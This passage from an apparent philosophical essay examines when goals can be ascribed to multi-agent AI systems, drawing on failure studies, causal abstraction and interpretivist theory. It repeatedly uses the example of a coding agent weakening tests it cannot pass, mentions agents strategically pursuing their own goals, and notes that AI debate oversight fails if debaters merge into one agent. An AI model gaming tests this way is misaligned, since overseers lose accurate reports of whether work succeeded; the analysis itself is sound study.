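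*AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed runs, uses categories that call for different stances. It distinguishes between an agent ignoring the agreed plan, an agent misreading what the user wants, and a failure to reach an outside service. An engineer can detect the first by comparing the agent's actions with the plan. To diagnose the second, she has to decide what the agent thought the user wanted, which means ascribing a belief to it.

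Bad behaviour can also be evidence for a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently", by strategically pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the whole system. A coding agent that submits the same useless repair five times is failing incompetently. If it instead finds a different way to weaken each test it can't pass, its repairs are no better, but the goal of making the tests pass predicts its behaviour quite well.

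### Mental terms as design tools

Computer scientists have ascribed beliefs to machines for decades, often while knowing exactly how the machines worked. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended the practice in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He ascribed beliefs even to thermostats, but observed that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward when we know a machine's structure and most useful when we know very little about it.

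Yoav Shoham made this idea a way of writing software in *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993). A programmer builds each agent out of beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and agents send one another messages such as requests and offers. For example, a programmer might write a rule that an agent commits itself to a requested action if it believes it can perform it. Shoham knew that mental terms were not always worth using. We could describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes on current whenever it believes we want it to, but we gain nothing by doing so, because we already understand how the switch works.

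Belief-desire-intention architectures developed the same idea further. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are plan-like states that we cannot reduce to beliefs and desires. Someone who has decided to fly to Sydney doesn't reconsider the trip every minute, so she can move on to booking a hotel. In a typical program, the agent updates its beliefs, considers its options, adopts some as intentions, and drops any intention it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995) described an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, with one agent for each arriving aircraft and others that helped put the landings in order.

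In these systems, beliefs and goals are parts of the design. An engineer can look up what one of the aircraft agents intends in the program's list of intentions, so she can use mental terms without leaving the design stance. The shop's coder may have a prompt that begins "Your goal is to repair the fault", which resembles an entry in such a list, but the prompt is only text given to a trained model, whereas a belief-desire-intention program has other code that acts on the listed goal. The coder's stated goal may not be the one that best predicts its behaviour, so the observer has to test it as she would test a company's mission statement.

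### How many failures come from the design?

If AI collectives fail mostly because of how engineers build them, we might learn most of what we need to know from the specification. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They examined 150 records closely to develop a list of fourteen types of failure, on which their human annotators agreed well. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 records. About 44% of the failures fell under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents, and 24% under checking the finished work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier figures of 42%, 37% and 21%, from just over 200 records.

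The 44% figure doesn't mean that an engineer could have predicted that share of the failures by reading the design. The category includes agents that disregard the task they were given (11.8% of all failures) or step outside their role (1.5%), which is the opposite of what the specification would lead her to expect. In the rest of the category, agents repeat steps, lose track of earlier messages or don't notice when to stop. A better design might prevent all of these failures, but so might a better model, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may reflect the limits of the models. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same five types of failure but calls them "agent execution issues", which attributes them to the agents.

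The clearest evidence that a collective's design matters is that changing the design can improve its results. ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, has agents play roles in a software company, much like the shop's planner, coder and tester. When asked for a Wordle game with a new word each day, it wrote one with a fixed list of words. When it built a chess game, its checks were too shallow to show whether the game followed the rules of chess. Clearer role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check that the program met its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. The shop could copy the second change by having the tester place an order with a discount code, as a customer would.

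These results show that engineers can improve a system by changing its design, but not that they can tell from a design how the system will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer can't use the list of fourteen failures to predict, from a specification alone, which her system is most likely to have, although it argues that coarser predictions look feasible. The specification can at least rule out some failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which derived types of failure from the records of particular systems, found thirteen role-specific types in a system with distinct roles and none in a simpler system that paired a solver with a verifier.

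A failure can also have several causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes. Suppose the planner shortens the customer's report and leaves out that the fault affects only returning customers. The coder repairs what the plan describes, and the tester confirms that the repair does what the coder claims, but returning customers still get the discount twice. A better summary, a question from the coder or a broader test would each have prevented this, so assigning the failure to one category is rather arbitrary. The coder and tester both did what their instructions required. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed, so the whole system needs to be checked as well as each component.

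Engineers can to some extent choose how much of a system the design stance covers. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code, not a language model, tracks progress, decides when to stop and verifies results. It claims that this eliminates design and verification failures, which together make up about two-thirds of the failures in the study by Cemri and colleagues. That seems optimistic for the shop. Code can enforce the limit of five attempts every time, but somebody has to know what a correct discount is before code can check for one.

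### How well does the architecture predict success?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict how well a system would perform. They tested nine language models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks. In the first kind of team the agents worked separately, in the second they debated, and in the third an orchestrator directed them. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and tasks, all with the same tools and overall computing budget.

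The effect of working in a team depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%, probably because different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used up its budget on messages.

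Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results and tested it on combinations they had left out. A simple version used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, and accounted for 36% of the variation in success rates. The full version, which added how the agents coordinated and how well a single agent did on the task, accounted for 37%. This improvement is tiny compared with how much the formula's accuracy varied from one test to another. The formula also predicted success rates poorly for a set of tasks they had not used to fit it.

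It did much better at choosing between designs, picking the best architecture for 87% of the combinations it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a formula based on capability alone. An engineer can therefore learn something from the architecture about which design is likely to suit a familiar kind of task, but much less about how often the system will succeed. The study did not try to predict how the system would go about a particular repair.

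Even the formula behind the 87% relies partly on measurements that Kim and colleagues got by running the systems, such as how many messages agents exchange and how much of their work overlaps. The trained models also affect what an architecture does. On a web-browsing task, putting a weaker model in charge of stronger ones improved results from 32% to 42% for Anthropic's models, but similar mixtures did worse for OpenAI's and Google's.

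The results on software repair are particularly relevant to the shop. Single agents resolved 52% of the issues on average, while the four kinds of team resolved between 44% and 51%. Each combination attempted only twenty issues, so these small differences may be due to chance. But they fit the study's best-supported finding, that adding agents helps less as a single agent gets better, and tends to do harm once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. If the shop switches to stronger ones, the planner and tester might become a hindrance even though the specification hasn't changed.

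The best size for a team also seems to depend on more than its design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. Kim and colleagues compared success rates across team sizes and found that one of Google's models did best in teams of seven, while a stronger one, when its agents debated, did best in smaller teams.

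The study shows that knowing a system's architecture leaves much of its performance unpredicted, which another method could try to explain. But the modest accuracy of these formulas is not evidence that the intentional stance would do better, because much of the variation they miss may come from chance or from details of the tasks that no goal would reveal. To find out, somebody would have to predict the same runs from ascribed goals and compare the results.

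### Are these only the designers' goals?

Someone might accept all this and still deny that the shop's system has goals. The engineer wanted working software and built the system to produce it, so on this view the goal is hers and the system is just her tool. Similarly, Altner notes that we treat companies as agents, but people also create them for a purpose and split them up or redesign them when they no longer serve it.

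Dennett answered this objection in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) with a story about a person who has himself frozen so that he can see the twenty-fifth century, and who builds a robot to protect his capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers that he can't foresee, so he must let it set its own priorities, and it might even act against his interests. All its goals derive from his. But natural selection shaped our desires because they helped our ancestors' genes survive, and Dennett argues that if the robot's goals aren't real because they are derived, ours aren't real either.

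A critic can reply that the robot's goals come from someone else's goals, while ours come from natural selection, which has none. That is a real difference in history, but an interpretivist has no reason to think it matters, because it doesn't affect which ascription predicts the robot's behaviour.

The objection is more convincing when the designer is still in control. If the engineer dictated every edit, the coder would be like the marionette, and we would do better to interpret the engineer. But she wrote the prompts last month and has not looked at the system since. It also isn't obvious whose goals the system is supposed to have borrowed. She wanted reliable software, the company that trained the models wanted them to be useful to many customers, and the person who complained wanted a correct bill. None of them wanted the coder to weaken a test. If it regularly does so, the goal of making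 the tests pass predicts its behaviour better than any of their goals.

The system can have a goal even though the engineer could change that goal in a minute by rewriting the prompts. Although an employer can move a programmer to another project, we still ascribe to her the goal she is working towards now. Depending on others for its goals may still affect the system's responsibility. Altner thinks that a group built to serve a fixed purpose may have goals and pursue them rationally without being autonomous enough for us to hold it to account as we would a person.

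Suppose the engineer decides on Friday that the shop should stop accepting discount codes, and goes home without changing anything. On Saturday another customer complains about a discount. The planner will still write a plan and the coder will start on the repair, although anyone predicting the system's behaviour from what the engineer now wants would expect it to leave the fault alone.

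## When does a group-level model predict an AI swarm better than a model of its parts?

Suppose a retailer uses a swarm of two hundred AI agents to keep its online catalogue consistent with its warehouse stock. No agent is in charge. Each one looks for a catalogue entry that seems wrong, checks it against the stock records and corrects it. A supplier is about to rename five thousand products, and the retailer wants to know how many entries will still be wrong on Friday. An observer could predict this by treating the swarm as a single agent with the goal of keeping the catalogue accurate, or by modelling the two hundred agents separately and adding up what they do.

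To compare a group-level model with a model of the group's parts, a researcher has to say exactly what the group-level model predicts and what would count against it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does this with mathematical models of cause and effect, starting from a single agent.

### An agent as something that responds

The framework uses two kinds of variable. Object variables record what happens, such as which entry an agent edits and whether the entry is then correct. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which records the rule that determines its value. For an agent's decision, this rule is the agent's policy, which is what it would do in each situation it might observe. For an outcome, the rule might be how often an edit of a certain kind succeeds.

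A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. A policy counts as an agent with a particular utility function if it is always the policy that a rational agent with that utility function would choose, whatever the other mechanisms are. A rational agent is usually defined as one that chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. For example, if the retailer starts to reject all edits to product descriptions, an agent that wants accurate entries should spend its time on prices instead. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew its decisions affected the world differently.

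Under this definition, even a rock is a perfect agent if its utility function gives every outcome the same number. No policy is then better than any other, so everything that happens is rational. The rock's constant utility is the mathematical version of the lectern's desire to stay where it is, and it yields no predictions that could turn out false.

The paper therefore defines a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition. So does the load balancer that always picks the server with the fewest connections, because it would follow the same rule even if that server lost every request. But the condition doesn't exclude every empty goal. An agent that changed its editing habits for no reason whenever the retailer changed its delivery charges would pass even if its utility function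 were constant. So we also need to know how much the ascribed goal helps us predict.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If we ascribe to the mouse a desire for cheese and allow for its mistakes, we can predict each move with 80% confidence. The average logarithm of the probability we gave to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A constant utility function scores zero, since it gives us no reason to expect one direction over the other.

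A high score can still be misleading. An agent that always edits products in alphabetical order gets the maximum score if we say that its goal is to do so. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals by their effects on the world, and they doubt that scoring a language model against the text it writes would teach us much. They also found that easy goals provide weak evidence. When they enlarged the area that an agent was supposed to reach in a simulated grid with a cliff, its score for reaching that area fell, because more policies would have got there anyway. Similarly, the goal of keeping the shop running might fit everything a swarm does and still help us very little.

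*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on which outcomes the observer measures. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed the swarm is, but less serious for the retailer, who has already chosen to predict the number of wrong entries on Friday.

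A more important limitation for her is that the score compares a goal only with random guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier compared a goal-based model with a rival model of the same behaviour. They considered a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. One model describes the triangle as an agent heading for a balloon, and the other as a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. Each model assigns a probability to the triangle's path. The observer gives the two descriptions equal odds at first, then updates them by Bayes' rule. The table shows how surprising each path was under each description, with lower numbers for better predictions.

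| Path | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Moves at random | 144.1 | 141.6 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the straight path to a balloon was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description. The agent description also fit the detour better, although the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough.

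This is close to the comparison the retailer needs, but the models did not use the same information. The agent model used a map of the whole grid, whereas the device model used only the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. The agent model's success may be partly due to the map.

### When several agents count as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses causal abstraction to extend its definition to groups. A causal abstraction is a simple model whose variables and interventions correctly mirror those of a more detailed model. For the catalogue, the detailed model would contain two hundred agents, each with its own policy and utility function. The simple model would contain one agent that wants an accurate catalogue.

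To connect the two models, the observer first decides which variables in the detailed model correspond to each variable in the simple one. She then needs rules for translating outcomes and interventions. For example, thousands of separate edits can become a number of correct entries, and telling fifty agents to ignore prices might become a change in how much the swarm as a whole cares about prices.

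She can then predict the result in two ways. She can make the change in the detailed model, see what all the agents do, and summarise the result. Or she can translate the change into the simple model and see what the single agent does. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same probabilities for every change she can translate, and also when she changes nothing. If the simple model also represents the group as an agent, the group is a collective agent.

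This is a demanding version of interpretivism, because the simple model must correctly predict what would happen if circumstances changed. The agents don't need to share an intention or even know about one another. However, the paper puts few general restrictions on how the observer translates interventions. A sufficiently complicated translation could account for most of the predictive success, which would then be wrongly attributed to the goal.

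### The actor and the critic

The paper's simplest collective agent comes from reinforcement learning, which often divides the work between an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims to maximise the reward actually received. The actor would choose an action with a high predicted reward even if the prediction were false, and the critic would achieve its aim by correctly predicting no reward at all.

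Suppose that the first action leads to a sunny place with probability 0.2 and the second does so with probability 0.7. Otherwise the system ends up in the shade. Reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the sun and 0.1 in the shade. A perfectly accurate critic works out the value of each action:

> First action: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
>
> Second action: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor picks the second action. If someone swaps the rewards, so that shade is better than sun, the critic's values become 0.74 and 0.34 and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that wanted reward would have made the same choice as the pair in both cases. The paper proves that this match holds for all values of these probabilities, so the single agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

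This explains why such a system as a whole clearly has a reason to influence whether it ends up in the sun, even though a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested treating the pair as one agent, but had not shown why this was legitimate.

The result depends on the critic being accurate. If someone freezes the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor will keep choosing the second action, and an observer who assumes that the system wants reward will predict the wrong one. The group-level model doesn't contain a critic, so it can't represent this change. A group-level model may therefore reliably predict how a group responds to changes in its surroundings but be useless for predicting the effect of a change to one of its parts. Even when the critic is accurate, the group-level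 model of this pair predicts the same action as the model of its parts, so its only advantage is simplicity.

### A shared goal is not enough

Agents with the same goal do not automatically form a collective agent. The paper gives an example in which two agents each choose between two options and receive the same payoff. In the catalogue, suppose each agent must choose between an old and a new format for product names. The shared payoff is 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently.

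A single agent controlling both choices would pick the new format for both. But two separate agents might both stay with the old format, because neither can do better by switching alone. A model that treats the pair as a single rational agent rules out this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction of the pair.

The model becomes valid if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose the new format. To predict a swarm as one agent, we therefore need to know both that its agents have the same instructions and what they expect of one another.

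### Ruling out an emergent agent

The framework can sometimes show that a group is not an agent. Proposition 16 of the paper covers groups whose members all have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Such a group is not a non-trivial agent if it has a valid group-level model that keeps every detail of what the members observe, and in which every change we could make corresponds to some real change among the parts. This is because if no member ever changes how it responds to what it observes, the group as a whole can't change how it responds either.

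Five load balancers with fixed rules therefore can't form a non-trivial agent, however cleverly they seem to share the traffic. The condition about detail matters because a crude description can make a group look more responsive than it is. Suppose the group-level model records only whether traffic is heavy or light. If customers switch from pictures to videos, the load balancers may behave differently during heavy traffic, and the group will seem to have changed its policy even though none of the rules have changed.

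The proposition's implications for the catalogue swarm are less clear. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training, so we could say that the model's policy is fixed and that it only reacts to new text. In that case the swarm can't be a non-trivial agent, even if it keeps the catalogue perfectly accurate. But if the agents keep notes on what has worked, we could also count those notes as part of their policies, which then change with experience. Orseau and colleagues would not need to settle this. They point out that a Go program may only react to the board and still be far easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its internal numbers.

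The paper suggests that such results could eventually provide some assurance about AI systems meant to check each other. For example, some researchers hope to get honest answers by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. This would fail if the debaters had become a single agent with its own goal. For now, the proposition gives one set of conditions under which no agent emerges, and the paper leaves open when one will.

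### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The researchers also tested how well a group-level model can predict a simulated group. They created five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, and each country had to choose how much to pollute. Every citizen had a utility function of this form:

> utility = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Here q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five countries. Citizens like some pollution at home, presumably because it comes with industrial output, but they dislike large amounts of it, and they dislike global pollution. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens.

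The group-level model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. A rational country would then choose:

> q = A / 2B − (D / B) × Q

Each country pollutes less when the world pollutes more. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of these changes to work out how each country's preferences changed as a result. They then used the model to predict pollution for 500 new sets of changes, under three ways of voting.

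Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the third method, a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone. The table shows the average error, summed over the five countries.

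| Voting method | Group-level model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The group-level model did very well for the first two methods and slightly worse than the baseline for the third. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is the least surprising. The citizens' utility functions add up to a function of exactly the form that the model assumes, so the country is a rational agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from fitting the model. The error of 0.142 for median voting is more impressive, because median voting wasn't guaranteed to produce a country that behaves like a rational agent.

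But the baseline only predicts that pollution will stay where it was before anyone's preferences changed. Beating it shows that the group-level model fits well, but doesn't show that it predicts better than a model of the citizens. The researchers calculated the correct answers from the citizens' own preferences, so a model of the citizens given those preferences would have made practically no errors under the first two methods. It would also have been quick to run, since all the simulation code runs on an ordinary laptop within minutes. Even the group-level model used information about the parts, because its neural network received the change in every citizen's preferences.

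A group-level model can fail under a random dictator. Pollution depends on which citizen each country happens to choose, and the average citizen's preferences are a poor guide to that person's. An observer who knew who the dictators were could work out the result from those five people's preferences. Without that information, even a perfect model of all 1,000 citizens could only give a range of possible results, so it would be fairer to test both models on the probabilities they assign than on a single number.

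The paper gives more modest reasons for using group-level models. The real group may be a black box on which nobody can test new interventions, or working out how all the members will respond to one another may take too much computing. The question may also be about the groups themselves, such as how one country would react to another's new policy. The retailer could have all of these reasons, but she would still need to check the model's accuracy on her own swarm.

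### Ten agents guess a number

Other researchers have looked for signs of a collective in groups of real language models without first ascribing a goal to the group. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten agents play a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether their total was too high or too low.

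The game is difficult for agents that think alike. If the target is 100 and all ten guess 15, they learn that their total of 150 is too high. If they all then drop to 5, their total is too low, and they may keep alternating between too high and too low. They do better if some change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

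One of his tests asks whether the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do:

> score = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each agent now; group next)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A positive score indicates synergy, meaning information that the parts carry only in combination. For example, suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and off otherwise. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty.

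When Riedl pooled the groups, the scores were above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so an observer with one swarm could hardly rely on the test. The groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions.

The conditions differed more in how the agents coordinated. Riedl could predict the group's next error from the guesses of three agents at a time only in the condition where agents thought about one another. Even there, the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so a model of pairs of agents would have captured most of this coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents each carry separately) predicted success on its own. Groups did better when they had both, perhaps because their members need to agree on what they are doing and play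 different parts in it.

Three of the four other models did about as well as GPT-4.1, although agents based on one of them, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about the feedback. Groups of the fourth, a small Llama model, mostly failed to stop swinging back and forth. All of these results come from one game, chosen because it rewards agents for complementing one another.

Riedl describes the change between conditions as a move from aggregates to collectives, but his tests don't establish group agency in the interpretivist's sense. Groups that received only the rules showed clear synergy while their guesses remained uncoordinated, so a group can have synergy without steadily pursuing anything. The synergy score also subtracts only what each agent on its own reveals about the group's next error. A good model of the parts would include how the agents affect one another, and might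 predict that error as well as a group-level model does.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that we should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. They acknowledge that the result depends on what we count as a part, which outcome we choose and over what period we measure it. They also observe that losing one part may destroy synergy, whereas redundancy makes a system robust. Copies that always act alike can provide only redundancy.

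This suggests that emergence may often be a poor guide to whether a group-level model will predict well. A team of ten specialists who each hold one piece of a plan has a lot of synergy, but an observer who ignores the individuals will be badly wrong when one of them is missing. Two hundred interchangeable agents have much less synergy, yet a single goal may predict their behaviour quite well.

### When the group-level model should win

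None of these studies directly tests when a group-level model predicts better than a model of the parts, but they give some reason to expect it in certain cases, such as when the members are replaceable and facts about particular members soon go out of date. Suppose the retailer replaces fifty of her agents with agents from another company. A model of the parts needs new measurements of those fifty, but a model based on the swarm's goal may need no change if the new agents are about as capable.

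The group-level model should also do well if the group corrects its errors. Suppose the observer can predict an agent's next edit correctly 95% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 36% chance of predicting twenty edits in a row. But if other agents keep finding and fixing wrong entries, the catalogue will end up accurate, and she can predict that result without predicting the individual edits that lead to it.

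A group-level model is more useful for large swarms because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs and even more groups of three or more, and Riedl and Rosas note that a complete analysis of how information divides among the parts becomes unmanageable with only six parts. A modeller could leave most of these interactions out of a model of the parts, but would first have to establish which ones don't matter. If the agents belong to another company, the modeller may be able to see only the catalogue.

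A group-level model is also more likely to predict better when the question is coarse. Knowing the swarm's goal helps predict how many entries will be wrong on Friday, but hardly helps predict which agent will correct the entry for a particular kettle. Which model predicts better can therefore depend on the question.

### When it should lose

A model of the parts should predict better than a group-level model when a few members decide what the group does. If 150 agents copy their product names from one trusted agent, the observer should study that agent, just as she should study the dictators in the voting simulation. A model of the parts is also better when the parts follow simple written rules, as the load balancer does.

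Conflicting aims are another sign that a group-level model may predict poorly, as they were on the carmaker's committee. Agents from several suppliers might maintain the catalogue together while each tries to make its own supplier's products more prominent. The swarm would then look as if it wanted accuracy, except on the entries where the suppliers' interests differ.

The group-level model will also tend to fail when someone interferes with particular members. If ten agents receive a false stock list, the result depends on which products they handle and whether other agents check their work. A model that contains only the swarm and its goal can't represent this, just as the single-agent model of the actor and critic couldn't represent a frozen critic. Adding the ten agents to the model would make it partly a model of the parts.

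### A fair test

The retailer could find out which method suits her swarm by holding a forecasting contest. It needs more than two entrants, because a model of the whole swarm might predict well without mentioning goals. If the number of wrong entries has fallen by a fifth every day for a month, anyone can extend the trend. She should therefore compare at least four models:

| | With goals | Without goals |
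|---|---|---|
| Whole swarm | The swarm wants an accurate catalogue and shifts its effort to wherever the errors are | Errors fall by a fixed share each day |
| Separate agents | Each agent wants to correct the entries it reads | Each agent's next edit follows a pattern in its past edits |

All four should have access to the same records, though each team can decide which to use. It would be unfair to give one model full logs of every agent and another only the daily totals. The retailer could then repeat the contest using only the information an outsider would have, which should favour the models of the whole swarm.

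The teams should also have equal computing budgets, covering both building the model and making the forecasts. If a language model works out what a swarm with the ascribed goal would do, that reasoning counts towards the budget. The team that models separate agents can save computation by simulating twenty agents and scaling up the results. This shortcut is legitimate, and forbidding it would make the group-level model look better than it is.

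The teams have to submit their models before the retailer makes changes that are absent from the records. For example, she might remove forty agents, block access to one warehouse's records, introduce errors into one product category, or give half the agents a different rule for naming products. Some of these changes affect the swarm's surroundings and others affect its members, so she should report the results for each kind separately.

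The retailer sets the questions in advance, some coarse and some detailed, and each team gives probabilities for the answers. She scores each team by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If one team gave a 70% chance that the errors would be gone by Friday and another gave 40%, and the errors are gone by then, they score −0.36 and −0.92. She needs many such questions, and several runs of each change, because the results will vary.

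Finally, she should repeat the contest with larger budgets. With enough computing power and complete records, the team that models separate agents could simulate the whole swarm and would probably catch up. If this takes a hundred times the budget, the swarm's goal is very useful in practice, even though predictors could in principle do without it. The comparison within the top row of the table matters just as much to the interpretivist. If the fixed daily trend predicts the effects of her changes as well as the goal does, the swarm may be no more of an agent than the bond market, and she has no reason to say that it wants an accurate catalogue.

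## Which unit should be interpreted: the model, one running copy, the ensemble or the swarm?

Before an observer can ascribe beliefs and goals, she has to choose a unit of interpretation, the thing to which she ascribes them. In the forecasting contest, the retailer treated her two hundred agents as the swarm, but she could have chosen a different unit. The agents might all run on one trained model that also works for her competitors, and her own staff might rewrite the agents' instructions every evening.

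Choosing the unit to interpret is easy with a person, and contracts and payrolls make it fairly easy with a company. It is much harder with AI systems. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) criticises people for asking what "the AI" wants before settling what "it" refers to, when the same model may run as many replicas on changing hardware. If a city archive uses a language model to date ten thousand old letters, for example, "it" could refer to at least seven things.

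| Unit | Example at the archive |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | The set of numbers that the archive and thousands of other customers all use |
| One running copy | The model as it works through one bundle of letters in a single conversation |
| Character | "Clio", the cautious librarian that the model plays when visitors ask questions |
| Agent with tools and memory | A copy that can search the catalogue, look up postmarks and save notes for tomorrow |
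| Ensemble | A hundred copies that each date the same letter, and a program that adopts the majority's answer |
| Swarm | A hundred copies that share out the letters, keep common notes and correct one another |
| Swarm and staff | The swarm together with two archivists who review its dates and revise its instructions |

These units overlap. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that even a "single" AI agent often consists of several running copies of more than one model.

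### What are people talking to?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), considers the simplest case, one person talking to one chatbot. He has received hundreds of emails from people who believe a new being has gradually emerged from their conversations with a language model. They often name it, and Chalmers calls it "Aura". They say Aura has its own beliefs and projects, and many are convinced it is conscious. Chalmers wants to identify what these people are talking to without first deciding whether it has a mind.

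Chalmers therefore uses a weaker notion than belief. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and likewise for quasi-desires. In a passage quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers explains that interpretivists define belief in exactly this way. He doesn't offer it as a theory of belief, though, because most philosophers think that real belief takes more than interpretable behaviour. He admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment and a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

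Congdon objects that the notion applies too easily to be useful, since even ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about its user. This is the overgeneration problem again, and predictive gain helps as it did with the thermostat. ELIZA used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, so attributing the desire to it doesn't improve the predictions of anyone who knows the rules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises a different worry: developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could explain why they seem to have beliefs. That matters for whether the quasi-beliefs are genuine, but much less for which unit has them. Someone who rejects interpretivism can still ask which unit we can best interpret.

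In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list Chalmers's five requirements for the thing we talk to. It should process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be a single unified system, and have reasonably coherent apparent beliefs and desires, which should be the ones we ascribe to it in our theories.

Chalmers thinks the trained weights are the wrong unit to interpret because they define an abstract function, don't change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. An interpretivist should care most about the last reason. One copy might be trying to work out when some letters were written while another is trying to sell shoes, and a goal broad enough to cover both would help us predict very little. But Congdon notes that a few preferences seem to persist across conversations, such as the support for animal welfare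 shown by Anthropic's Claude models. We could ascribe these to the model itself and use them to predict how any of its copies will behave.

Hardware is also a poor way to pick out a running copy, because one server usually handles many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from New York, Texas and California. The running copy is therefore a virtual thing, the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is still one cart that customers can rely on even though computers around the world keep track of its contents.

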